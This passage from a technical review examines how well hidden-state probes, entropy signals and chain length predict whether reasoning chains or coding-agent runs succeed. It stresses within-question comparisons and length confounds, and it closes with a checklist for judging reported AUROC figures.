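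They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along the learned directions, pushing a hidden state whenever its score fell below those of three quarters of the correct training chains. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH, and from 74.6% to 76.0% on BBH. These percentages are consistent with steering correcting 12 answers and spoiling 4 out of 150 on GSM8K, 11 and 3 out of 150 on MATH, and 11 and 10 out of 75 on BBH. Taken together, the gains on the two mathematics sets are unlikely to be chance. However, the experiment has no control with random directions of the same strength, which would show whether the learned directions matter.

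Nearly all of the effect of steering came from the first phase. Steering only in that phase gave the same results on MATH and BBH as steering in every phase, and two fewer correct answers on GSM8K. Yet the scores generally separate correct from incorrect chains better in later phases. Early steering can change everything the model writes afterwards, but most of the work is done by the later phases.

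### Failure prediction in agents

The same problem affects tests of agents, models that work on a task over many turns, for example by editing files and running tests. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed collections of runs in which the same agent had tried each task several times. In the collections where they counted the pairs of runs behind a pooled AUROC, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models.

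The table shows their results for 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. "Within task" means both runs have the same task and model.

| Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUROC | Within task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task, without the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

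Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise with more turns does not come only from shorter runs dropping out of the later rows. In another collection of 67,074 runs from a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed near 0.5 through the first 20 turns.

Model strength may explain the difference. Across 17 models in a third collection, stronger models' failures were harder to predict within tasks (correlation −0.66). Probes on the hidden states of two open models averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks during the first ten turns. An effect of about 0.05 or more would probably have shown up in at least one of them, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

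### Length as a second shortcut

Hard questions tend to produce long chains and wrong answers, so length can predict correctness without any measure of reasoning quality. Althoubi's AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 came from length alone. Length also affects any signal that depends on a sum or an extreme value over the steps.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *U-Space* by sorting answers into ten groups by number of tokens, computing the AUROC within each group and averaging the results. They used three reasoning models on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their signal, the U-Lens, multiplies the average entropy of the chain by a measure of doubt. They compute doubt from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, along directions derived from words that express uncertainty or certainty.

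| Signal | AUROC | Drop with lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.162 |
| TokUR (effect of small changes to the model's weights) | 0.696 | 0.094 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.044 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.018 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.018 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.015 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.018 |

Before answers were matched by length, length alone beat most of the established signals, including several that need extra computation. Matching made length nearly useless and TokUR much worse, but most of the other signals performed almost as well as before. Matching doesn't remove differences in difficulty, though. Braun and colleagues sampled one answer per question in each run, so two answers of equal length could still belong to an easy question and a hard one.

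One can also fit a curve that predicts the signal from length and use only the residuals. The result can depend on the choice of curve. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compares four similar corrections for measures of how hidden states move, and finds that the strength of one effect varies with the correction.

Length can predict correctness even when question difficulty is held constant. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. For most models, shorter chains were right more often, mainly on harder questions. A smaller share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted correctness more consistently, with a significant correlation for all ten models. Choosing the chain with the smallest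 share out of 64 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. Someone who only wants to pick the best chain therefore has no reason to remove length from a signal, but should check that the signal does better than picking the shortest chain.

The relation between length and correctness also varies between models and tasks. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.3% for chains of moderate length and 44.4% for the longest tenth. Accuracy declined much less for QwQ-32B and hardly changed for Qwen3. Althoubi found that, for all eight models, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 outside the original kind of problem.

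The choice of where to read a chain can also let length affect a test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor of agent failure, which read the first 25% of each run. Its AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 when it read a fixed number of turns covering a similar amount of text. Finding the 25% mark requires knowing the run's final length, which alone scored 0.614. PAIR's phases also depend on the total number of steps. This is harmless for ranking finished chains, but it means the score can't be computed while a model is still writing.

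Separating training and test data by question stops a probe from memorizing which questions the model gets wrong, but the probe can still learn what hard questions have in common. He et al. separated their data this way, and their ordinary probes still lost most of their advantage when comparing responses to the same question.

### When difficulty is useful information

A question's difficulty is a good reason to doubt an answer when a user is deciding whether to trust it or refer it to a person. In the example at the start of this section, half of the eight answers are wrong. A user who accepts the four answers with a score of 0.9 and refers the rest to an expert would accept only one wrong answer. The pooled AUROC is the right measure for this use, provided that the test questions have a similar mix of difficulty to the user's own. The signal should still beat a prediction from the question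 alone, which is available before the model writes anything. On held-out problems, Bulut's question-only baseline reached 0.83, and adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, a difference that could be chance with 33 chains.

Difficulty also helps in deciding which questions should get more computation. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling chains for a question until 32 had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 chains. They then weighted the votes by the logit gap over the last 500 tokens, where information about correctness is strongest. This reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 chains, and used 18% as many tokens. The early signal reduced the number of tokens, while the late signal accounts for the gain in accuracy, since a plain vote over the reduced samples reached 78.4%.

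All samples for one question share its difficulty, so only within-question ranking can help choose among them. Probes often add little to simpler methods here. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a within-question AUROC of 0.65 for a probe over 1,019 questions, compared with 0.64 for counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples. Good ranking may also fail to change a weighted vote. If four wrong chains agree on an answer and score 1 each, and the only right chain scores 2, the ranking is perfect but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2.

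Deciding whether to stop a run early also requires information that distinguishes between runs on the same question. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets. On one set of 500 tasks, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162, while taking them in turn solved 53. The estimates started from another model's record on the same tasks, and token use was known in advance, so gains on new tasks would probably be smaller. In a similar replay with another model, a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not improve on this method. The researchers estimate that stopping would start to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

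### Checklist for a reported AUROC

- Does it compare chains for the same question? If the study has one chain per question, it cannot.
- What do the question alone and the length alone score on the same chains?
- Did the researchers keep all chains for a question on the same side of the split between training and test data?
- Could one compute the signal at the moment of the decision, or does it depend on the finished chain?
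- How many questions have both right and wrong chains? Thousands of chains from 20 such questions are still only 20 questions.
- Will the user compare answers to different questions, or choose among answers to one?
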